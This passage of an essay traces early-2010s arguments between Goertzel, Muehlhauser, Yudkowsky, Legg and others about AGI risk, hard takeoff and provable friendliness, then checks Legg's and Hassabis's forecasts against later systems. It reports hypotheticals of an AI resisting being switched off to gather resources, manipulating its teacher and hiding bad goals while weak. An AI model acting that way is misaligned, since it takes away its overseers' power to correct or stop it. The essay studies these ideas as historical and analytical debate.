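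It explains less about the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that he did not think reinforcement learning was enough for intelligence, and in "Magical Categories" he mocked the idea of training a network on won and lost chess games. He thought the training examples left too much open about what a network would learn, so a lower error rate on handwritten digits would not have changed his mind.

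Neither Goertzel's long attack on the institute in October 2010 nor the first part of his debate with Muehlhauser, its executive director, in early 2012 discusses neural networks. In that debate Muehlhauser listed what was new in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a paper he wrote with his colleague Anna Salamon, and mentioned "breakthroughs like AIXI", which suggests he was looking for progress in work like that. The poor record of neural networks probably made them easier to ignore, but this is an inference from what people left out of their arguments.

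### Goals that somebody can read

The preference for designs with readable goals is much better documented. To show in advance that a machine will be friendly, its makers must be able to say what it is trying to do. This is simple for AIXI, because the reward is a term in its formula. Whatever a trained network is pursuing is spread over its connection strengths, so its makers have to infer it from behaviour.

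In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser said that to make an AI build the most accurate possible model of reality, he would program it to approximate two ideals, Solomonoff's method of prediction and the rule of choosing whatever has the highest expected value. Goertzel used probability theory in his own system but doubted that these ideals offered much guidance. One classic argument for probability as the correct way to reason assumes that a reasoner who can reach a conclusion by several routes will give it the same probability each time. Only a mind with unlimited computing power could always do this. Someone with just 1,000 beliefs would have to check 499,500 pairs of beliefs for consistency, as well as larger combinations.

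Muehlhauser answered that finite minds can approximate this ideal, and that science had succeeded by doing so better than faith or tradition. Goertzel replied that no theorem shows that imitating the ideal is the best policy for a mind with very little computing power. He was right, but the lack of a theorem doesn't make his own mixture of methods more likely to work.

The preference was about what people ought to build, but it could easily lead someone to expect that AGI will take that form. One reader of the dialogue thought the LessWrong community had done something like this. He said its members automatically pictured an AGI as a computer program with nothing person-like about it, and that they assumed this more than they argued for it.

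Muehlhauser's writing gives less support to the charge. He told Goertzel that predicting technology was hard and that many different paths could lead to an intelligence explosion. His papers from this period used the term "de novo AI" for designs not based on the human mind, and one of them considered only those designs, for lack of space. Readers who saw only tidy designs in the institute's papers might well have come to think of them as the likely ones. But this is a guess, and the evidence for a slide from "should" to "will" is little more than one contemporary complaint. Yudkowsky's remark to Hibbard about reinforcement learning was a technical judgement about what would work.

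### Why a partial copy of the brain looked worst

Risk writers discussed brain-like AI mostly as something to avoid. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI*, an undated wiki entry, defines it as AI that copies most of its functions from the human brain, and says people consider it less safe than the alternatives. The argument compares two ways a machine might be safe.

| Route | Does it inherit human values? | Could its makers prove something about its goals? |
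|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain emulation | Yes, if the copy is faithful | Probably not, but they may not need to |
| AI designed from scratch | No | Perhaps, if the design is clean |
| Neuromorphic AI | Partly at best | Probably not |

Eth, who compared the three routes in 2017 while at Yale, attributed this ranking to Bostrom. In 2014 Bostrom explained why the ranking also counted against work on emulation. He expected the first emulations to be crude, with distorted versions of human minds. Even before that, the research would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI. A project aiming at the safest kind of brain-based AI would therefore help produce the most dangerous kind first. He thought it might be better to start by improving human intelligence, for example by genetic engineering.

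The comparison with AI designed from scratch is the weak point, because nobody had a clean design with a proof. The table compares a hypothetical advantage of designed AI with the known messiness of brain-inspired systems. The opposite ranking can also be defended, since people have long experience of predicting creatures with human drives, and an AI that needed company to learn might be easier to raise well than a perfectly rational AI unlike humans.

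That defence works less well for Legg's design than for some others. Legg planned to borrow the brain's method of learning from reward, and temporal-difference learning works the same way whatever the reward is. A machine could have a dopamine-like error signal and no interest in people, so the criticism applies to his design with some force.

Fear of neuromorphic AI can't explain why people doubted that it would work. Anyone who worries that a partial understanding of the brain will soon be enough to build AGI has accepted a large part of Legg's view. That fear is a reason not to rush this route or publicise it. Bostrom's explanation also came five years after Legg's 2009 forecast, so it is poor evidence of what people thought then.

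### Researchers who kept quiet

Legg's explanation was that many people agreed with him but did not say so. In the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he wrote that few AGI researchers argued on the internet because they were "too busy doing things", and that most of those he knew had almost no online presence. They also kept the term "AGI" out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks. He warned a reader that the members of the AGI mailing list were a very particular subset of the field.

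If Legg was right, the surviving blogs and mailing lists give a distorted picture, because they overrepresent people with time to argue and no academic reputation to protect. The 2011 survey is a partial check. Sandberg and Bostrom promised anonymity, and brain-inspired designs got as many votes as completely artificial ones, which is more than the arguments on LessWrong would suggest. But people who attended a conference on machine intelligence were already fairly open about their interest, and the survey could not count those who stayed away. Legg was in a good position to know what his colleagues thought, but he also had a reason to believe that some of them silently agreed with him.

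Goertzel said people around the Singularity Institute, on the other side of the debate, often hinted at great unpublished discoveries about Friendly AI. He doubted that these existed but couldn't rule them out.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel was outspoken, so the fullest record of the dispute concerns his project, OpenCog, rather than Legg's. In the autumn of 2010 he wrote about OpenCog on his blog, and readers influenced by the Singularity Institute told him they hoped it would fail. One said that going ahead with an AGI without being 100 per cent sure of its safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. He replied with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, where he defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progressing towards advanced AGI without a design for provably safe AGI is highly likely to end the human race.

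Goertzel had not found the institute's argument set out in one place, so he assembled it from four premises he had heard from people there. In a LessWrong discussion of his post, readers replied to most of his objections. One found it odd that he had felt the need to reconstruct the argument, since his version matched what they had been reading on the site. Another said that if nobody could link to a well-organised statement of it, the institute should treat writing one as urgent.

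**A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.** Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, but suggested, without much confidence, that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages crushing other beings. One reader agreed, saying that intelligence beyond a certain point required empathy. Others replied that human psychopaths manage well enough without it, and asked how much empathy people have for an *E. coli* bacterium.

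Goertzel had a better objection, which he said he had made to Salamon and several others at the institute. He said nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build a roughly human-like one with goals that looked friendly, raise it with care and integrate it into society. This answers the argument from random minds, but it doesn't show how accurately people can design a mind. Programmers don't write random strings of characters, almost all of which would be useless as programs, yet their programs still have bugs. One commenter made this point about accounting software. Bugs turn up in whatever the makers have not specifically tested, and they can't fully test how a machine will treat people once it is far more capable than they are. When somebody suggested that the machine could fix its own bugs, the commenter asked who would fix the bugs in that ability, and how its makers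 would know that it meant the same thing by "bug" as they did.

**Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may quickly diverge into something that doesn't respect them.** Goertzel replied that human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms and seem fairly robust. That is true of people, who all have similar brains, but it is little evidence about a machine whose brain is different. One reader thought he had misstated the premise. In this reader's view, the main worry was that giving a machine roughly human values is very hard and most programmers underestimate the difficulty, rather than that the values would drift later.

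Goertzel partly agreed. He wrote that human values are "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and concluded that the best way to pass them on was to live and work with the machine. A commenter replied that what a mind can learn depends on the kind of mind it is. Generations of parents taught their children not to have sex before marriage, with limited success, even though children are born wanting approval. Tigers sometimes bite even handlers who have treated them kindly.

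**Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people will have little hope of stopping it.** A hard takeoff is a rise from about human level to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks. Goertzel thought one was possible but that nobody could estimate the odds with much confidence. He considered it very unlikely until a machine had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected gradual progress up to that point. Some of the institute's other critics also doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could overtake the world within a month.

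But a gradual approach can still be dangerous. One reader imagined that an AGI's makers publish its source code, or that somebody steals it. Each version then designs its successor, and its developer must decide how long to spend checking that the successor has the same values. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the design takes ten days and a careful check takes another ten. After 100 days, a careful developer has gone through five generations and a careless one has gone through ten. If each unchecked step has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the careless developer has about a 40 per cent chance of ending up with corrupted goals, and also has the more advanced machine.

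**A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless it starts from a provably friendly design.** Goertzel had no strong view of the odds, which he thought depended on features of AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early versions. He also doubted that provable friendliness was possible. A proof about a real computer depends on the laws of physics, and our understanding of those changes. It also needs a precise goal, and nobody knew how to define "safety" precisely. He suspected that any intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power would be unpredictable to some degree. He thought his own GOLEM design might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

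Several readers accepted that a complete proof was out of reach. One pointed out that such a long proof would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program itself. He still saw a wide range of options between waiting for a proof and building an AI and hoping it works out, and thought researchers should move a good way towards more proof. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, took a similar middle position, that no method was likely to guarantee friendliness but it was sensible to look for ways to improve the odds.

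Goertzel also wrote that most knowledgeable futurists familiar with the institute's view rejected it, including Robin Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil. A LessWrong reader asked for a source for Bostrom's position.

### "Almost sure" and "better safe than sorry"

Goertzel's main complaint was that the institute's supporters changed their claim when he challenged it. In 2010 Salamon guest-lectured in a course Goertzel taught with his father at Rutgers University. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he objected, she said there was at least some risk, and with stakes so high it was better to be safe than sorry.

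If the chance of a hard takeoff is 90 per cent, and the chance that it goes badly is also 90 per cent, the chance of disaster is 81 per cent. With chances of 20 and 30 per cent, it is 6 per cent. Goertzel was right that arguments for a 6 per cent risk don't support a claim of near certainty. But a 6 per cent chance of human extinction would be an excellent reason for caution by itself, so being right about this helps his case less than he seemed to think.

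His case also relied on the argument that caution is dangerous. He thought that AGI might be humanity's best hope of surviving its other technologies, and that it would cure diseases that were killing people every day. Suppose other technologies carry a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year, and AGI would remove it. Waiting 30 years to make AGI perfectly safe would then carry about a 6 per cent chance of extinction, which would cancel out the benefit of the added safety. If the yearly risk is 0.02 per cent, waiting is clearly better. Much of the dispute over whether to build early depends on this comparison, but neither side put figures on it.

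### Toddlers first

Goertzel proposed building early AGI systems and studying them, rather than working on theory alone. His examples were "artificial toddlers", helpers for scientists, characters in video games, and robot maids and butlers. Researchers would study the ethics of these systems as well as their abilities, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then know much more when deciding what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies from going wrong.

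Goertzel acknowledged one serious danger in this plan, that malicious people would take the early systems and misuse them or rush ahead to something superhuman. He considered that separate from the Scary Idea, but at least one reader had always thought of it as part of the same problem. The reader has a point, since Goertzel's plan creates the systems that somebody might steal.

The institute's supporters had a different objection, that one of the toddlers might take off. Goertzel replied that he thought a takeoff was very unlikely before a machine had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person. If he was right, toddlers are safe to study, but the lessons may not carry over to more capable machines. Yudkowsky had argued against Hibbard that a machine with bad goals could look fine while it was too weak to act on them, and this could be true of a well-behaved toddler.

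Some people on the institute's side partly agreed with Goertzel. In a discussion of Muehlhauser's interview with Pei Wang, one LessWrong reader wrote that Friendly AI might require toy models and experiments before anyone turned on the actual system. The same reader thought Goertzel's real point was that the institute exaggerated how bad it would be to get a machine's values only 95 per cent right.

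### What Muehlhauser conceded

Muehlhauser and Goertzel agreed at the start of their dialogue that involuntary death was bad, that technology could prevent it, and that humanity was on a risky course. In March 2012 Goertzel repeated his complaint that nobody had written up the Scary Idea properly. Michael Anissimov, a long-time member of the institute's staff, had promised him a rigorous version but not delivered it, and Goertzel suspected that none existed.

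Muehlhauser, the institute's director, said that the Scary Idea was commonly held there and that no clear, formal argument for it had ever appeared, at least to his satisfaction. He planned to try to formalise it and write up whatever he came to believe. His statement confirmed the factual part of Goertzel's complaint, 12 years after the institute was founded. Outsiders who rejected the idea were therefore not ignoring a published case, though the lack of one doesn't show that the idea was false.

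Muehlhauser offered his paper with Salamon as the latest statement of the basics. They claimed that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. Goertzel agreed with nearly all of this and called it "plain vanilla Singularitarianism", because it did not say that destruction was likely. But he objected to the paper's treatment of his AGI Nanny. Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that a Nanny would probably require a way to keep an AI's goals fixed while it rewrote itself. Goertzel thought that a machine could be well beyond human intelligence without radically rewriting itself.

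They also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would pursue. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that nearly any such machine would try to protect itself, keep its goals and gather resources. Goertzel thought this held only where many separate AIs competed. Muehlhauser answered that the argument did not depend on competition, and he seems to be right. A machine built to prove theorems will prove more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off, whether or not it has rivals.

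Goertzel's other example was a superintelligence whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He felt this goal was stupid in some sense he couldn't define, and doubted that a real superintelligence would keep it. Muehlhauser asked why the machine would give it up, since that would lead to fewer Mickey Mouses, a worse outcome by its own standards. Goertzel replied that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real minds run partly on processes they don't deliberately control, and their goals may drift. This is a reasonable point about real systems, especially learning systems, but the same kind of drift could also lead a machine to stop caring about people.

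In April they turned to Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Goertzel thought it might be true in principle but asked why anyone should care. Builders need to know which goals an actual project is likely to produce. They can't learn that from Bostrom's claim, though it does imply that they can't rely on intelligence alone to produce good goals.

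### The chicken and the egg

Legg's position on the order of work was close to Goertzel's, but his reason was simpler. He saw a "chicken and egg" problem in making AGI safe before anyone knew how it would work. One reader replied that researchers can check designs on paper without building them.

The best support for that reply comes from Legg's own field. Hutter derived his worry about a robot that manipulates its teacher from AIXI's formula alone, and nobody could have built the robot. Yudkowsky's objections to Hibbard's 2001 plan were also thought experiments. Both men identified a danger through analysis years before anyone could have met it in practice.

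But finding a flaw in a design is easier than showing that it has none, and both of these designs had written goals. Legg expected AGI to contain a large learned model in place of the cortex, and no model of that kind existed in 2011. An analyst could study the reward signal in advance, as Yudkowsky had done with Hibbard's, but not what the rest of the machine would learn from it.

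## How the forecasts compare with what was built after 2012

Large learned models of the kind Legg expected now exist, and several of his dates have passed. Some of his forecasts are easy to check because he publicly gave numbers and listed abilities. Hassabis gave almost no dates before 2012, but he said whole-brain emulation was at least 50 years from producing AGI, and so far nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. Hassabis's broader prediction, that the brain would supply AGI's algorithms, is harder to assess.

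### 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020

Legg based his computing forecast on LINPACK, a test that times a computer as it solves a huge set of equations. The TOP500 list uses it to rank the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. His graph in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* showed the first machine reaching 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2019, and he predicted that the trend would "roughly hold" and reach about that speed by 2020.

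The fastest machine in November 2020 was Fugaku, in Kobe, which scored 4.42 × 10¹⁷ according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2020), or 44 per cent of Legg's figure. Fugaku reached 2 × 10¹⁸ on another test, HPL-AI, which allows the less precise 16-bit arithmetic that machine learning often uses. Jack Dongarra, one of TOP500's compilers, didn't think low-precision speeds should count, because most scientific work uses 64-bit numbers (insideHPC, *ARM-based Fugaku Supercomputer on Summit of New Top500*, 2020).

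LINPACK uses 64-bit numbers too, so Legg's forecast of 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 was wrong by his own measure. Frontier, in Tennessee, passed that speed in 2022. The fastest machine of 2008 reached 10¹⁵, so Legg had forecast a thousandfold rise in 12 years. The actual rise was about 440-fold, which is a small error for such steep growth.

His next figure, 10²⁰ before 2030, is much further from being met. In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine took first place with 2.198 × 10¹⁸, according to TOP500 (2026). It still led in November, as Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reported, and the combined score of all 500 machines was less than a fifth of 10²⁰. The top score grew fivefold in the six years after November 2020 and would have to grow 45-fold in the next three to reach 10²⁰.

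The list no longer shows where most of the computing power is, though. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports that AI companies are buying up the chips and memory that new supercomputers need, and that two sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, have the equivalent of about 2.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at best, so the two sites come to about 2 × 10²¹, or 20 times Legg's figure for 2030. These are theoretical peaks in low precision, so they don't make the forecast correct as he wrote it, but they matter to his purpose, which was to show that AGI would not have to wait for hardware.

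Legg concluded that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. The supercomputer Fugaku had 44 times the power he estimated for a brain, and nobody could build an AGI with it, which fits his conclusion. He also said that faster computers would make it easier to search for algorithms and let researchers use inefficient ones. These benefits turned out to matter more than how a computer's power compared with the brain's. Language models learn from thousands of times more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and the companies that train them still can't get enough chips.

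### A substitute for the cortex by about 2019

Legg expected the models that would stand in for the cortex to be hierarchical, temporal and generative. By February 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 had all three properties. It had 48 stacked layers, processed words in order, and could generate text because it had learned to predict the next word.

Filling the cortex's role is a stricter requirement. The cortex handles sight, hearing, language and planning, and a substitute would have to do most of this well enough for a system that learns from reward to be built around it. GPT-2 handled only text, and often lost coherence within a page. Other networks recognised images and speech, but they were separate systems. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a better candidate because it worked with images as well as text and could attempt a very wide range of problems. If GPT-4 qualifies, the form Legg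 predicted had arrived by his date, but the function came about four years later.

He was wrong about where the models would come from. GPT-2 and its successors are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published in 2017 for translating between languages. To interpret "it" in "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", a transformer gives every earlier word a relevance score, perhaps 0.7 for "trophy", 0.2 for "case" and 0.1 shared among the rest, and mixes information from those words in these proportions. This operation is called attention. Older language networks processed a sentence one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words in its training text at once, which suits graphics cards well.

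None of the methods Legg named led to this, although his list ended in "etc." It is easier to predict that a large field will solve a problem than to predict how. He did better in doubting that research on the cortex would help AGI soon, since the designers of the transformer took nothing from that research.

### A proto-AGI by the end of 2019

In 2011 Legg predicted a "proto-AGI" that would combine learned vision, hearing, movement control and language, and solve simple new problems. By his deadline, researchers had built systems that learned each ability, but nobody had combined them all in one system.

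DeepMind came closer in May 2022 with Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent*. Gato was a single transformer with about 1.2 billion adjustable connections. DeepMind converted all of Gato's data, including image patches, words, button presses and robot joint movements, into one kind of sequence and trained the network to predict the next item. After training on 604 tasks, the same network could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

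Gato could not process sound. It learned its games and robot skills mainly by imitating recordings of specialised agents that had already mastered them. Its results on new problems were mixed. When the team left the Atari game Boxing out of the training and then gave Gato examples of it, the earlier training did not help it learn the game.

Some readers of Legg's old forecast thought Gato confirmed that he had been about right. One thought a laboratory could have built something adequate in 2019 if it had really tried. That is plausible, but Legg predicted what he would see, and he hadn't seen it by 2019. Nando de Freitas, a senior member of the Gato team, made a much bolder claim. He wrote on Twitter that "the game is over" and that the remaining work was mostly scaling, by which he meant building bigger and faster models with better memory and more kinds of data.

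Google DeepMind's Gemini, released in December 2023, could take in sound as well as text and images, and a version for robots followed in March 2025. Together they fairly clearly cover Legg's list. His proto-AGI therefore arrived between about two and a half and five years late, depending on how much Gato's lack of hearing and weakness with new problems matter.

### Learning many games and carrying lessons between them

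In 2011, an interviewer asked Legg what milestone would mean human-level AI was within five years. He said a system would have to learn a wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it learned between them.

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, but like the 2013 system it learned each game from scratch. Transfer between games came later, with language models. In November 2025 DeepMind presented SIMA 2, which uses Gemini to play three-dimensional games from the picture on the screen. In its own evaluation, DeepMind reported that the system could take an idea such as mining in one game and apply it to harvesting in another.

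In March 2026 the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, an independent test of something similar. It consists of small, unfamiliar interactive games that the player has to work out by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The best AI system at the time of release scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent.

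On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores came from runs with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the model each new state of the game and sends its moves back to the test.

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. The foundation treats its score, 62.7 per cent, as the one to compare with other systems.
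- The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its maker's own features. For Astra these were OpenAI's tools for managing context, the material a model has in view at any moment. This harness gave 99.9 per cent.

The Next Web argued in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that the higher score owed more to software than to intelligence. This is only partly fair, since even without OpenAI's features Astra scored more than twice as much as Claude Opus 5 had in July. But the 37-point gap suggests that Astra's ability to keep track of a long game depends heavily on help from outside the network. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

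Whether Astra meets Legg's milestone depends on what "learn" means. It works out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and it must be using general knowledge from elsewhere, which is a kind of transfer. But playing a game does not change the network, so without a saved record it would have to work out the same game again the next day. The games are also played on a simple grid of coloured cells, which is much tidier than the stream of perception Legg described. If the milestone counts as met in September 2026, his answer implies human-level AI by about 2031.

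### What Legg and Hassabis say now

In December 2025 Legg told the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry that there was a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after that. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with the 50 per cent, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently claimed that AGI already existed. Legg, who had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came, called this premature.

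Two months later, on 25 November, he brought his timeline forward during a run of striking results in mathematics and physics, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. It is not clear from these reports whether he meant the beginning or the end of that year.

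Hassabis's forecast has moved much further in less time. He told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, which means 2030 to 2035. In February 2026 he narrowed this to five to eight years, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). At Stanford a few months later, in the conversation McDowell introduced, he said about 2030, give or take a year. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The forecast of about 2030 that people often attribute to him is therefore outdated.

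The latest year in Hassabis's forecasts fell from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes part of this change to progress with agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It also notes that he has admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI seriously. The forecast may still be sincere, but this is a reason to give it less weight than one he had no motive to publicise.

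The two founders also mean different things by AGI. Hassabis means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. He has said its arrival would be marked by "true creativity", including the ability to ask the right scientific questions as well as answer them. This is close to Legg's full AGI, which would come in roughly 2031 to 2034 on his December 2025 figures. In February, Hassabis gave the same range. By October, he expected a demanding kind of AGI at about the time Legg had expected the minimal kind.

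### Whether the definition moved

Legg's date has hardly changed since 2009, but his wording has.

| When | What Legg was forecasting | His date | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | "Roughly human level AGI" | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 | He gave no test |
| 2011 | Human-level AGI, a term he called rather vague | Most likely 2025, mean 2028; 50 per cent by 2028 in the interview | He named the games milestone as a sign that it was close |
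| December 2025 | Minimal AGI: an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50 per cent by 2028 | It passes tests of all such tasks, and people with full access to the system search for months without finding a weak point |
| December 2025 | Full AGI: the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies | Three to six years after minimal AGI | It can match exceptional people as well as typical ones |

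A critic could say that Legg kept his date by lowering the target. He used to forecast a single milestone, human-level AGI, but he now forecasts an easier one first and puts the harder one in the 2030s. If "human level" once meant the abilities of the best people as well as typical ones, his forecast has slipped by several years.

Legg's defenders can answer that "roughly human level" most naturally describes an ordinary person, which is the standard for minimal AGI. They can add that the new definition is more precise and, if anything, stricter. A system fails the new test if testers find one ordinary task it can't do, whereas in 2011 Legg expected a human-level machine to be worse than people at some things. The old wording is too vague to settle which reading is right, and that is a fault in the forecast.

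The unchanged date hides a change of mind, too. The log-normal curve that Legg described in 2011 gives a 43 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2025 and 64 per cent by the end of 2028. Anyone who held that view and then saw 2025 end without AGI should have lowered their estimate for 2028:

(64 − 43) / (100 − 43) = 0.37

Legg said 50 per cent. By late November 2026 the same curve gives about 27 per cent, but he had reportedly gone up to 65, so he has not simply kept his old estimate. Either recent progress made him more confident, or minimal AGI is an easier target than the one he originally had in mind. Both are probably true, since he revised his estimate in November, in the middle of the new results.

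AGI did not arrive in 2025, but that doesn't refute Legg's original forecast. The mode is the single most likely year, and Legg always put the chance of a later arrival above 50%.

Recent systems don't fit neatly on Legg's scale. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859. He had developed it over about six weeks with the company's Claude model. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. VentureBeat reported that Lean's developers certified both the statement and the proof, although the institute that offers a prize for the problem still listed it as open. Producing such a proof looks like an ability of full AGI. Yet Hassabis had complained in February that models able to win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad still made elementary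 errors, calling this "jagged intelligence". A system like this can have some of the abilities of full AGI while failing the test for minimal AGI. If the ordinary weaknesses are the last to be fixed, the gap between Legg's two stages may be much shorter than three to six years.

### How much of this came by the brain's route

Hassabis said at Stanford that the only scientific development to surprise him in 15 years was how well transformers worked for language. He hadn't expected that a system could learn language from the internet without acting in the world, through a robot or in a simulation. This counts heavily against the plan he described in 2010, when he hoped neuroscientists would find out how the brain gets from perceptions to concepts. Language models learned to use concepts by training on text people had written, and perception came later.

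Much of the progress also came from scale. Children learn to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of the words a language model reads, so the brain's method must need far less data, whatever the two have in common. The Riemann proof was reliable because Lean, a logic program that isn't modeled on neurons, checked it. A system in which a neural network proposes steps and a logic program checks them looks more like one of Goertzel's hybrids than a copy of any brain circuit, though its two parts are much more loosely connected than he wanted.

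Hassabis suspects, however, that language models get some contact with the real world through the people who rate their answers, because those people live in it. Developers use the ratings as a reward, so this is reinforcement learning, arguably the part of AI most closely connected to the brain.

The use of reinforcement learning in recent systems is also the strongest evidence for the brain-inspired route. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which described training a language model by rewarding it for correct answers. One version, which had no worked examples to imitate at this stage, learned by itself to reason at length and check its work. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics exam rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. This design, a large predictive model with reinforcement learning on top, is very close to the one Legg sketched in 2009.

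The details are less brain-like. Roughly, if the model writes 16 answers to one question and four are right, each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the steps in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. (The method also rescales these numbers.) This resembles the old idea that animals learn from the difference between the reward they expected and the one they got. But temporal-difference learning matches the dopamine recordings because it corrects a running prediction of future reward from one moment to the next, and this method has no such prediction. The model also learns from freshly written answers, whereas DeepMind's Atari system learned from a store of old experiences.

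The brain influenced mostly the division of labour, and most of the algorithms came from elsewhere. This fits Legg's position better than Hassabis's, because Legg had expected machine learning to supply the largest part.

The best argument for looking to the brain again is that current systems still lack some of its abilities. In February 2026 Hassabis described models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world", because they stop learning once their makers release them. He also thought they were poor at long-term planning. In April he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as the main problems left to solve, according to Tom's Guide. His doctoral research was on the hippocampus, which stores new events quickly without erasing old knowledge, an ability he wants machines to have.

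Some researchers are borrowing from the brain again. *Titans* (2025), by Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research, adds a memory to a language model that keeps changing while the model is in use. The memory is based on the observation that people remember surprising events best, so it stores most strongly whatever the model predicted worst. The team tested it on models far smaller than commercial ones.

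This is still a thin connection to neuroscience. The borrowed idea is a general fact about human memory, and the program implements it with the usual mathematics of neural networks. People could also notice that chatbots forget without studying the hippocampus. OpenAI took an engineering approach to the same problem, raising Astra's score by managing what the model keeps in its context. If methods like that turn out to be enough, neuroscience will have contributed little more than it had by 2015. A machine that learned continually by replaying new events into a slower memory would be much better evidence for Hassabis's 2010 plan.
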